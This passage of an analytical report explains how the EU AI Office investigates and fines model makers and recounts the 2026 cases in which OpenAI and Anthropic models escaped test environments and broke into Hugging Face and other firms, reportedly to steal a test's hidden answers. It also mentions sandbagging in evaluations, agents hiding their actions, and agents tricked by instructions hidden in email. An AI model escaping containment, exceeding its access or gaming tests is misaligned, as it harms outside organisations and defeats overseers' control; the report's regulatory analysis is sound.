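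It is legally unsettled whether the duties apply before a model goes on sale. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that companies must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the duty to manage risk lasts throughout that life. Technology companies dispute this. Article 55 supports the Commission's position by mentioning risks from a model's development. However, a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research before that point. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself could therefore argue that the Office has no authority over it yet.

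### What the July Action Plan adds

On 7 July 2026, while access to Mythos was still uncertain, the Commission presented a plan for dealing with AI in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine main actions, three of which concern the most advanced models:

- a European centre of expertise, or "evaluation capacity", that can test models for dangerous abilities, due in 2027
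- a "blueprint" that sets out how developers can give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities, due by the end of 2026
- a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for defence, also due by the end of 2026

The evaluation capacity matters most for the AI Act because the safety code calls for independent evaluators, and most of the leading ones are outside the EU. The Commission wants to fund a European alternative that covers at least cybersecurity and helps companies meet this requirement. The European evaluator's findings would also reach the AI Office, because signatories attach outside evaluations to the reports they submit.

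The new body won't certify models or decide whether a company has broken the law. It could save the Office's small safety unit a lot of technical work, but it could be in an awkward position if it depends on companies for access and its findings later support a case against them. The Office had to work without it during its first months of enforcement.

The blueprint responds to the Mythos dispute. Developers have decided who gets early access, often without explaining their criteria. The Commission wants clear criteria for giving access to hospitals, energy companies, researchers and public authorities, and a plan for what to do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. But the document states that the blueprint will create no new obligations for developers, so Anthropic could still refuse access to a European power company.

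The testing platform is for defenders and is not used to check compliance with the AI Act. Participants arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so the platform is of little use to anyone the developers have refused access.

Bertuzzi reported that critics saw the plan as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork, and the article called it "a patchwork of existing regulatory tools and new initiatives". Much of the plan fits these descriptions. It urges governments to carry out cybersecurity laws they should already have put in place, tells companies to fix their software faster, and lists research programmes the EU was already funding. The evaluation capacity is new, but in July it was only a promise to invite applications.

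The plan's emphasis on basic security is easier to justify. AI finds security holes faster than people can fix them, and a hospital with outdated software is vulnerable whether or not ENISA has access to Mythos. The plan includes a competition to develop AI that helps fix these holes and a pilot campaign for widely used open-source software. These measures could prevent more break-ins than another round of talks with Anthropic.

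They do little about the EU's dependence on American models. The Commission estimates that building comparable European models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. By comparison, the plan lists about €200 million in EU research money for AI in cybersecurity under the current long-term budget. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative member of the European Parliament, argued that the deeper problem was the infrastructure that models run on.

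Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing the day before the Commission presented the plan, argue instead that EU rules focus too much on the companies that develop models and too little on the organisations that use them. An AI agent with access to a company's email can do harm even if the underlying model has no flaw, for example by following a malicious instruction hidden in a message. They want limits on what agents may do, records of their actions and a way to suspend them quickly.

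The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the safety code requires developers to keep monitoring their models after release. But a developer can't decide which files a bank opens to its AI assistant, or notice every time the assistant misbehaves. Article 55 puts no duties on the bank, whose security falls under the EU's cybersecurity laws and the authorities that enforce them. The AI Office could therefore find that a model's maker had done everything right and still have no power over the bank's mistake that let the attacker in.

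## How an investigation runs, from first question to fine

The AI Office investigates models under one set of rules and AI systems under another. If it suspects that a company has underestimated its model's ability to hack, it uses Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, and any fine falls under Article 101. If it suspects that a chatbot's pictures lack machine-readable marks, it uses Articles 75 to 75d, most of which the AI Omnibus added in July 2026. Those articles give the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, which go further than the model rules in several respects.

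| | Models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Yes | Yes, voluntary or compulsory |
| Technical access | Yes, down to source code and weights | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| On-site inspections | No | Yes, inside the EU |
| Questioning staff | No express power | During an inspection |
| Binding commitments | Only from makers of models with systemic risk | From any company under investigation |
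| Daily penalties | No working rules | Up to 5 percent of average daily turnover |
| Duty to publish decisions | None | Yes, with the company's name |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), or the Procedural Regulation, adds the procedural details for models. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the powers did. The gap made no practical difference because the Office did not send its first formal requests until 24 August.

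The rules for investigating AI systems need a separate regulation. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, described a ten-page draft, on which the Commission took comments until 9 November and which it planned to adopt by the end of the year. The Office can investigate systems without the regulation, but companies then know less about how they will get access to the evidence.

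### Where a case comes from

The Office can act without a complaint. It receives risk reports and incident notices from the makers of the most capable models, and it may check whether companies keep to the codes they signed. The Scientific Panel can send it a qualified alert, and national authorities can ask it to act.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three channels for outsiders. Anyone can use the public complaint tool to report a suspected breach that falls to the AI Office. Companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream" companies) can complain through a separate channel about the model maker's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. People who work with an AI company can report it confidentially through the whistleblower tool, and the Act extends the EU's general protection against retaliation to them.

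An ordinary complainant has no right to an investigation, because Article 85 only requires the authority to take the complaint into account. A downstream company must do more, setting out the facts, identifying the provisions and explaining why it thinks the model's maker broke them. If its complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them.

That right won't help a company that is afraid to complain. Uuk (2026) warned in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that a model's maker could retaliate by raising prices, degrading the service or cutting it off. Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default. The final text protects "confidential information",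 which may well include a name, but has no express rule on complainants. Relying on that would be risky for a start-up whose only product runs on one company's model. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) asked for better protection of informants in cases about AI systems too.

### From conversation to formal questions

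The Office prefers to start with informal compliance talks, and the European Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where those talks are not enough. The Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", which the Office may offer a model's maker before it asks for information, access or corrective measures. Unlike the informal talks, an invitation to a structured dialogue counts as a step in an investigation and restarts the deadline for a fine.

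The Office then sends a request for information. In it, the Office must give the legal basis and purpose, list what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. It can ask a model's maker for the documentation the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

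Under EU law, the Office can make two kinds of request about AI systems. A company may ignore a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct. If the Office makes the request by formal decision, the company must answer but can challenge the decision in court.

Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction. The Office nevertheless titled its first requests to model makers "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Despite that title, a company that ignores a request can be fined, because Article 101 lists failure to comply among the grounds for a fine.

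### Opening up the model

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do this to check whether the company complies, but only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also do this to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, without first exhausting its written questions.

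The Act mentions access through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Procedural Regulation makes this much more concrete. The Commission may demand:

- access through an application programming interface (API), the connection over which other software sends questions to a model and receives answers
- internal access, up to every level that the company gives its own employees
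- the source code
- the model's weights (its trained parameters)
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with the model

An evaluator with only API access sees just the model's answers and may not notice if it performs badly on purpose. Uuk cites a warning from METR, which tests advanced models, that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Access to the weights could let an evaluator examine the computations behind an answer, or briefly retrain the model to find out whether it has abilities it normally refuses to use.

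Uuk also asked for an explicit right to test a version without safeguards as well as the finished one. The final text doesn't mention this, but employee-level access should cover such a version if the company's own engineers can use it.

The Commission has to specify the means, components, conditions and deadline in its decision. It may also set minimum technical requirements, including for speed, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. Evaluations have no minimum length, although Uuk had asked for enough time to match the model's complexity and risk.

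Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission would agree, but technology companies dispute that their duties start that early, so the first demand for a pre-release evaluation could end up in court.

Unusually, the Commission may require the company to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the company could read the evaluators' questions, it might work out what they suspect and adjust the model's behaviour before they finish.

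### Who runs the tests

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It normally looks for them through a public call and can keep a standing list. It can also hire them under the EU's procurement rules or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with an AI company. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Each expert makes a declaration of interest. If the company under evaluation doubts that an expert qualifies, it can send the Commission a reasoned objection. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the company right.

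None of these ties leads to automatic exclusion. An expert who advised Google last spring could still test a Google model this winter if the Commission considers the expert independent enough. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk accepts that such a strict rule would be impractical for now, because many people who know how to test these models work for the companies that make them. The proposal was therefore to admit people straight from industry until August 2028 and tighten the rules afterwards.

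Uuk also wanted to bar experts from joining an AI company for 12 months after their appointment, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at one has a reason to be lenient. The Commission did not adopt this rule. It would have been a safeguard with few drawbacks, though it might have put off some good candidates.

### Orders and emergency measures

If the Office finds a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the model's maker to comply with its basic duties, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission may also ask for measures against that risk. Although these are formally requests, a company that refuses one can be fined.

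Withdrawing a product stops its supply, while a recall also covers copies customers already have. In the amended Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, recalling an AI system can mean taking it out of service or disabling its use. For a model that runs on its maker's servers, a recall would presumably mean switching it off for European customers.

A company can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the maker of a model with systemic risk proposes suitable safeguards during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and drop the matter. Any company under investigation over an AI system can make a similar offer. The Office must give reasons if it rejects an offer, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

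The Commission may order interim measures against a model's maker, such as keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act, meaning that the evidence supports this at first sight. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, wanted the Commission to delete this power. It argued that the AI Act provides for interim measures only against systems, and that the Commission can't give itself new powers in an implementing regulation. The second point is right in general, but Article 93 already lets the Commission ask providers to restrict or withdraw a model. A court would have to decide whether the Procedural Regulation creates a new power or describes an urgent use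 of the existing one.

Article 94 of the Act gives model makers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. CCIA Europe also complained that companies would have no right to be heard beforehand, which goes too far given these rules.

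Uuk, by contrast, criticised the same provision as too narrow. It allows interim measures only before proceedings open, which Uuk called an arbitrary limit because a danger may become clear halfway through a long case. The Commission kept the limit, so in that situation it would have to rely on an ordinary request under Article 93.

### Formal proceedings and the right to reply

In a case about a model, the Office can use its powers to gather information and test the model before proceedings open, so it may already have most of its evidence by then. Opening proceedings is a step towards a fine. If the Commission then finds no grounds for one, it closes the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them later, for example if it relied on misleading information or the model's risks have changed significantly.

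If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in an official EU language and on no more than 50 pages. Each page can hold up to 4,700 characters, so the limit is close to 40,000 words. Annexes containing only evidence don't count toward it. The company can ask for more time before the deadline, but must give reasons.

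A company under investigation has no right to an oral hearing. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that competition cases offer both a hearing and an independent officer who settles procedural disputes. Written replies are quicker, but a dispute over how a model works might be easier to resolve if both sides' engineers could meet. BSA had the better argument, but the Commission did not follow it.

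The company can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document the findings mention, after the Commission blacks out other people's business secrets. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the rest of the file without redactions, and the company must name them in advance. They can't tell the company what is in it. If they take a job with the company or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must report this and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

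This protects a competitor or customer whose confidential papers are in the file, but it also means the engineers who know the model best may never see some of the evidence. The outside advisers have one week to ask for a version that their client can read. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the advisers. Its internal papers and correspondence with national authorities stay closed to everyone.

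The procedure for AI systems is similar. The Office must explain in its preliminary findings which measures it is considering, and the company can see the file under negotiated terms. According to Rijo, the draft rules would again give full access only to outside advisers.

### Inspections and questions to staff

For AI systems, the Office can also send inspectors, who may enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy books and data, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. The Office must notify the national authority beforehand, but the market surveillance regulation allows inspectors to arrive without warning the company. The same regulation lets officials obtain products under a false identity, so they could sign up for a chatbot posing as ordinary customers.

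If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the planned force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach, but can't demand its case file or decide whether the investigation was necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the Office's decision is lawful.

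During an inspection, Article 75a(4)(d) allows officials to ask the people concerned, their representatives or staff for oral or written explanations, and to record the answers. The questions must relate to the subject and purpose of the inspection. The Office can impose daily penalties to obtain correct and complete answers, although the EU courts have long held in competition cases that the Commission can't force a company to admit an infringement.

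Articles 88 to 94 contain no equivalent. To find out what a model's developers noticed before an accident, the Office can send the company written questions, test the model or invite the company to talk, but it can't enter the building and question an engineer.

The division may not be strict in practice. The Office is allowed to use what it learns from inspecting a chatbot for any purpose under the AI Act, which seems to include a case about the model the chatbot runs on. The company would surely object if the inspection looked like a pretext for building such a case.

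### How high the fines can go

The maximum fine depends on the rule and on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For large companies, the ceiling is a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is higher. A turnover of €100 million and one of €20 billion give these results:

| Breach | Ceiling | At €100 million | At €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as sexual deepfake systems | 7% or €35 million | €35 million | €1.4 billion |
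| Other rules for AI systems, such as missing marks | 3% or €15 million | €15 million | €600 million |
| False or incomplete information about a system | 1% or €7.5 million | €7.5 million | €200 million |
| Model rules, including refusing access or giving false information | 3% or €15 million | €15 million | €600 million |

For the smaller company, 3 percent is €3 million and 7 percent is €7 million, so the fixed amounts are the maximum fines. The percentages set the maximum when turnover is above €500 million, or above €750 million in cases of false information about a system. The actual fine has to reflect the gravity and length of the breach, among other things. The Commission can fine a model's maker only if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

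For breaches involving AI systems, the lower of the two figures caps a small firm's fine, instead of the higher. EU law defines these firms as companies with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for missing marks and €700,000 for a banned practice.

Lawmakers wanted to protect start-ups, but the rule also protects small nudification businesses. If such a company has revenue of €1 million a year, the fine can't exceed €70,000, which would hardly deter a profitable business. An order to take the app off the market would hurt the company more.

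The AI Omnibus gives part of this relief to "small mid-caps", somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. The €100 million company in the table could well be one, in which case its maximum fine for missing marks falls from €15 million to €3 million. Its maximum for banned practices stays at €35 million, because the new rule doesn't cover those fines. When a firm outgrows the small category, its maximum fine for a banned practice can therefore rise from €3.5 million to €35 million, even if its turnover has barely changed.

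Article 101 has no special rule for small firms. A start-up that trains its own general-purpose model and has an annual turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €15 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine the start-up that much, but it decides the amount using its own judgement.

The Office can also impose periodic penalties on companies that ignore its orders about systems. The limit is 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The wording could almost mean 5 percent of annual turnover per day, but that cannot have been the intention. The limit is about €2.7 million a day for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and about €13,700 for one with €100 million. After 219 days, the larger company would owe €600 million, as much as the maximum fine it could face.

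Uuk noticed that the draft Procedural Regulation also referred to periodic penalties for model makers, although neither it nor the Act set out grounds, a procedure or a limit for them. The final text has the same gap. Until lawmakers close it, the Commission will find it hard to use daily penalties against a company that refuses access to its model, and will have to rely on a fine or on restricting the model.

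### Deadlines and courts

The Commission has five years to fine a model's maker, counted from the breach or, if the breach is continuing, from the day it ends. Each investigative step starts the five years again, up to a total of ten. If a breach ended on 1 March 2027, the Commission would initially have until 1 March 2032. A request for information on 1 March 2031 would extend this to 1 March 2036. If the Commission opened proceedings in 2035, it would still have to impose any fine by 1 March 2037, unless a court case suspended the time limit.

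Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too. Rijo reported that the draft for AI systems has similar rules, with six kinds of investigative step that restart the time limit. These periods are long for an industry that replaces its leading models every few months, and a fine in 2037 for a model from 2027 would punish the company but do little to make anybody safer.

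A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The judges can reassess the amount themselves and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the decision, so the company may have to ask the court separately for a suspension.

The public will learn more about cases involving AI systems than about model evaluations. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance and binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty. Neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation requires it to publish the results of a model evaluation, even in summary. Uuk had asked for redacted summaries, which would have let outsiders judge how thoroughly the Office tests models.

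### What industry asked for and what it got

The Commission published its draft of the Procedural Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe feared that companies would have too little chance to defend themselves and that officials might expose their most valuable secrets. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quoted the draft at length, so readers can trace the changes.

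| Draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| At least 14 days to reply | Four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Reply of up to 50 pages | Exceptions for complex cases | Still 50 pages |
| One week to object before the Commission discloses disputed secrets | Longer in complex cases | Still one week |
| Broad list of access rights | API access preferred, and only as a last resort | Same list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
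| Power to have logging "disabled and removed" | No such power | Power to have it disabled |
| No formal way to object to an expert | A right to object | Reasoned objections, plus declarations of interest |
| Scientific Panel members as evaluators | No direct appointments | Direct appointments remain |
| Investigative steps restart the deadline for a fine | A closed list of steps that only pause it | Unchanged |

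The industry won some time and more say over experts, but little else. On access, CCIA Europe failed to get a rule that the Commission evaluate models only as a last resort, but the Act already requires something close to that when the purpose is to check compliance. The Procedural Regulation can't override the Act, so a company could still challenge an evaluation that the Office launched without asking for documents first.

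The security objections are stronger. BSA pointed out that regulators otherwise expect companies to guard their weights closely, and cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, that listed 38 ways to attack them. The safety code lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the company's premises or in secure hardware. If the Commission took a copy of the weights instead, thieves could steal them from a second place, and public bodies have sometimes failed to keep secrets.

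The Commission addressed part of this concern. Its experts must have security measures in place, and the final text applies the Act's confidentiality article to them, which requires them to protect the data and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission also does not have to take a copy of the weights. It could examine them on the company's own machines, which would give evaluators most of what they need.

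Logging involves a conflict between two kinds of security. CCIA Europe argued that companies need logs to detect intruders and to meet their own cybersecurity duties. If someone stole an evaluator's password while the logs were off, the company might never find out. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments instead, while BSA proposed a logging method agreed by both sides. The case for keeping logs is strong when evaluators have access to the weights, but much weaker when they only send questions through an API, because a thief could do far less damage with that access. The Commission may switch off logging only "to the extent necessary", so it can treat the two situations differently.

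BSA also pointed out that a model's maker may have no legal right to let officials into the computers it runs on, since many models run on someone else's cloud and anyone can host an open-weight model. BSA wanted the Commission to limit its demands to infrastructure that the maker owns or controls and to approach other hosts directly. The Commission did not add this limit to the final text, so a company might receive an order that it can't carry out without someone else's permission.

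## The first information requests and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases

In late July 2026, days before the Commission gained its powers over model makers, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The Next Web reported that the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its hidden answers. One of them was Sol, OpenAI's flagship model. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented". Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had assumed from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI lab was behind it.

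Anthropic similarly disclosed on 30 July that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report from the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been testing how well their models could attack and defend computers, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Models in such tests are supposed to attack only practice targets, but these models reached the public internet and got into real systems.

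Both companies told the Commission before they told the public. On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that the two would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* cites an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. If so, OpenAI thought the Act might cover the incident, though it may simply have been cautious.

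The hack was also the subject of the first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a new UN body of 40 experts. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief on 21 September, gives two explanations for the hack. The simpler is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. The more worrying is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring.

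The AI Office could more easily build a legal case on the simpler explanation, because officials can compare a company's test environment with the security measures in the safety code. It would be much harder to show that a company should have noticed its model acquiring an unintended goal.

### The August requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Two days later, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission had left out other developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. Virkkunen named no companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

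The requests covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access developers give to external testers, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- **Monitoring:** how developers watch what people do with a model after its release

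Officials probably had the July break-ins in mind, though none of this was expressly about them. Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

In the same week, the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv had found that many model makers had published only a thin version of the required training-data summary, or none. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the official form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

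The copyright requests have attracted less attention but could lead to a penalty sooner, because anyone can check whether a company has published a form. The Office needs specialists, confidential documents and perhaps access to the model to decide whether a laboratory's security is good enough.

Later news reports mixed up the two groups. A Reuters interview with Virkkunen, published by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security in late August, and about transparency and copyright only afterwards. Euractiv's account is more convincing because it dates from the week of the requests, and because far fewer than 30 companies are likely to make models capable enough for the safety duties to apply. Reuters also put the possible fine at 7 percent of turnover, but that is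 the ceiling for banned practices, and the ceiling for breaches of the model rules is 3 percent.

The one new fact in the interview was that the Commission had also sent requests to Chinese companies. These requests matter because the leading Chinese developers have not signed the safety code, so the Office can't count on them for the regular reports that signatories send.

According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer would first get another request and would risk a fine only after that. The law appears to allow a fine for ignoring the first request, so the Office is being more lenient than it has to be. In early October, Virkkunen was still assessing the answers.

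| When | Who received questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| From 24 August | Some developers of the most advanced models, including Chinese ones | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use |
| The same week | More than 30 AI companies | Copyright and summaries of training data |
| Probably October | OpenAI and Anthropic | Models that broke out of test environments |

### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

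On 9 October, Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the meeting covered incidents in which developers lost control of models, and two technical trends. One was "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

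Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in the opening speech, Virkkunen mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Italian site adds that agents had attacked Hugging Face and other companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States.

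The safety code encourages companies to use more outside testing, but the Office has no obvious power under the Act's model rules to investigate independent evaluators. Those rules bind providers, and an evaluator that tests somebody else's model usually isn't one. If a model escapes from an evaluator's computers, the Office can still ask the model's maker how it chose and supervised the evaluator.

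Virkkunen told Reuters on the same day that the Act could deal with rogue AI systems and rejected complaints from technology companies that it was already out of date. Virkkunen argued that lawmakers had allowed for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside expertise and continued monitoring instead of writing rules for particular technologies. This is a fair defence of how the Act is written, but it doesn't settle whether the Act applies to models in testing, which became the main legal question a few days later.

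After the meeting, panel members contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The announcement doesn't mention a qualified alert, which would have added little because the companies had already disclosed the incidents and the Office was already asking questions.

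Yoshua Bengio sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel that assessed the Hugging Face breach, so the Office had access to someone who had studied the incident closely. But OpenAI might object if the Commission later appointed him to evaluate one of its models, because the UN panel had already published critical conclusions about the breach.

The EU panel met again on 23 November, five months after its experts were appointed and for the first time in person. The Office reported on its first enforcement actions. The experts, who were already helping with live cases, discussed what their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control should cover.

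### What the Office asked about the break-ins

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

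Virkkunen didn't name any company in a speech at a summit in Dublin that day, according to Constantin. The speech described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which are the three subjects from August, so it doesn't show that the Office had already sent questions about the incidents. However, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) credits the commissioner with disclosing the requests sent to the two companies, and Punto Informatico reported that Virkkunen had confirmed an investigation into them.

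Later statements are better evidence of when the requests were sent. The Commission wrote in November that the panel had contributed questions on the incidents "since" its special meeting, so at least some of the incident requests must date from after 9 October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources placed the requests in October. If Euronews was describing the same requests, the Office sent them within five days of the meeting.

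The Commission may have sent both companies further requests in November. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November summarised a report by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked them for "additional information", but that may refer to the October requests.

According to the Commission's November statement, the companies had to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any of the incidents affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

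The first question covers more than the break-ins the companies had made public. The safety code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, so a company that caught a model leaving its test environment before it did any damage might not have told anyone. Through a formal request, the Commission can find out about such cases at these two companies. It can also fine a company that answers a formal request with false or incomplete information, so the answers carry more weight than the documents the companies had volunteered.

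The Office probably asked about the EU to find evidence that the incidents fell within its authority. The best-known victim, Hugging Face, is American. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, so the Office would be in a stronger position if it could show that a model had entered a European company's systems or that the Hugging Face breach had harmed European customers.

The question about changes made since the incidents matters because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine model makers began. If either company kept using an inadequate test environment after that date, the Commission could rely on the later conduct.

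Henning also reported a question about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers often watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes while it works. If that reasoning becomes shorter, harder to understand or less faithful to what the model does, developers may notice an escape only when the victim complains. A risk assessment that relies on such monitoring would then need revising, even if nothing else about the model had changed.

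### Formal proceedings in December or January

On 4 December, Bloomberg's Gian Volpicelli reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. People familiar with the matter told him that proceedings could open that month but might slip to January, according to Stanciuc. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was "currently assessing" the companies' answers.

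The two statements are compatible, because officials can prepare a case while they read the answers, and the spokesperson didn't deny that they were doing so. But the Commission had not opened proceedings in early December, and it could still decide that the answers were good enough.

The story spread quickly and became more definite as other outlets repeated it. On the evening of 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) reported that the companies were expected to face investigative procedures, which is close to the original. Yicai's headline the next day said they faced a formal investigation, although the text below it gave the more cautious version. The word "investigation" had also appeared in coverage in October, when the Office had only asked questions.

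A regulator that sends pointed questions about an incident is investigating it in the everyday sense, but formal proceedings are a separate step. Even if the Commission opened them in December, a fine would be many months away.

### The argument that the Act doesn't apply

OpenAI and Anthropic have a possible defence that doesn't depend on how well they ran their tests. In October, legal experts told Euronews that the AI Act might not cover the incidents at all. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

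1. The Act does not cover research and testing on a model before its maker puts it on the market.
2. The break-ins happened during tests.
3. The Act therefore does not cover the break-ins.

The text of the law gives good support to the first premise. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. Lawmakers wanted to let developers experiment without first meeting all the requirements for a finished product.

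The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Commission would have trouble using this limit. Although the phrase seems to fit a model loose on the internet, the Act uses it for planned trials in which a developer tries out an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. Neither company planned to test its model on strangers' computers.

The second premise is true, but it doesn't quite connect with the first, because the exemption depends on whether the model was already on the market, and companies also test models they already sell. The Next Web's description of Sol as OpenAI's "flagship" suggests that it was a commercial product by July. In Anthropic's case, reports refer to "some of its Claude AI models" and to a "recent" model, so it is less clear whether those models were already on the market.

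If a model was already on sale in the EU, its maker can't rely on the words "before they are placed on the market". The company could argue that it was testing a different version, for example one without the usual safeguards. The Commission would probably reject that argument, because its guidelines count further development by the same company as part of the same model's life. But the guidelines don't bind a court, which might give more weight to how much the two versions differed.

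The experts' argument is much stronger if the model was unreleased, because the Commission would have to explain how a company can break a provider's duties before providing the model.

### The Commission's three answers

People in or close to the Commission have given three different reasons why the Act could still apply.

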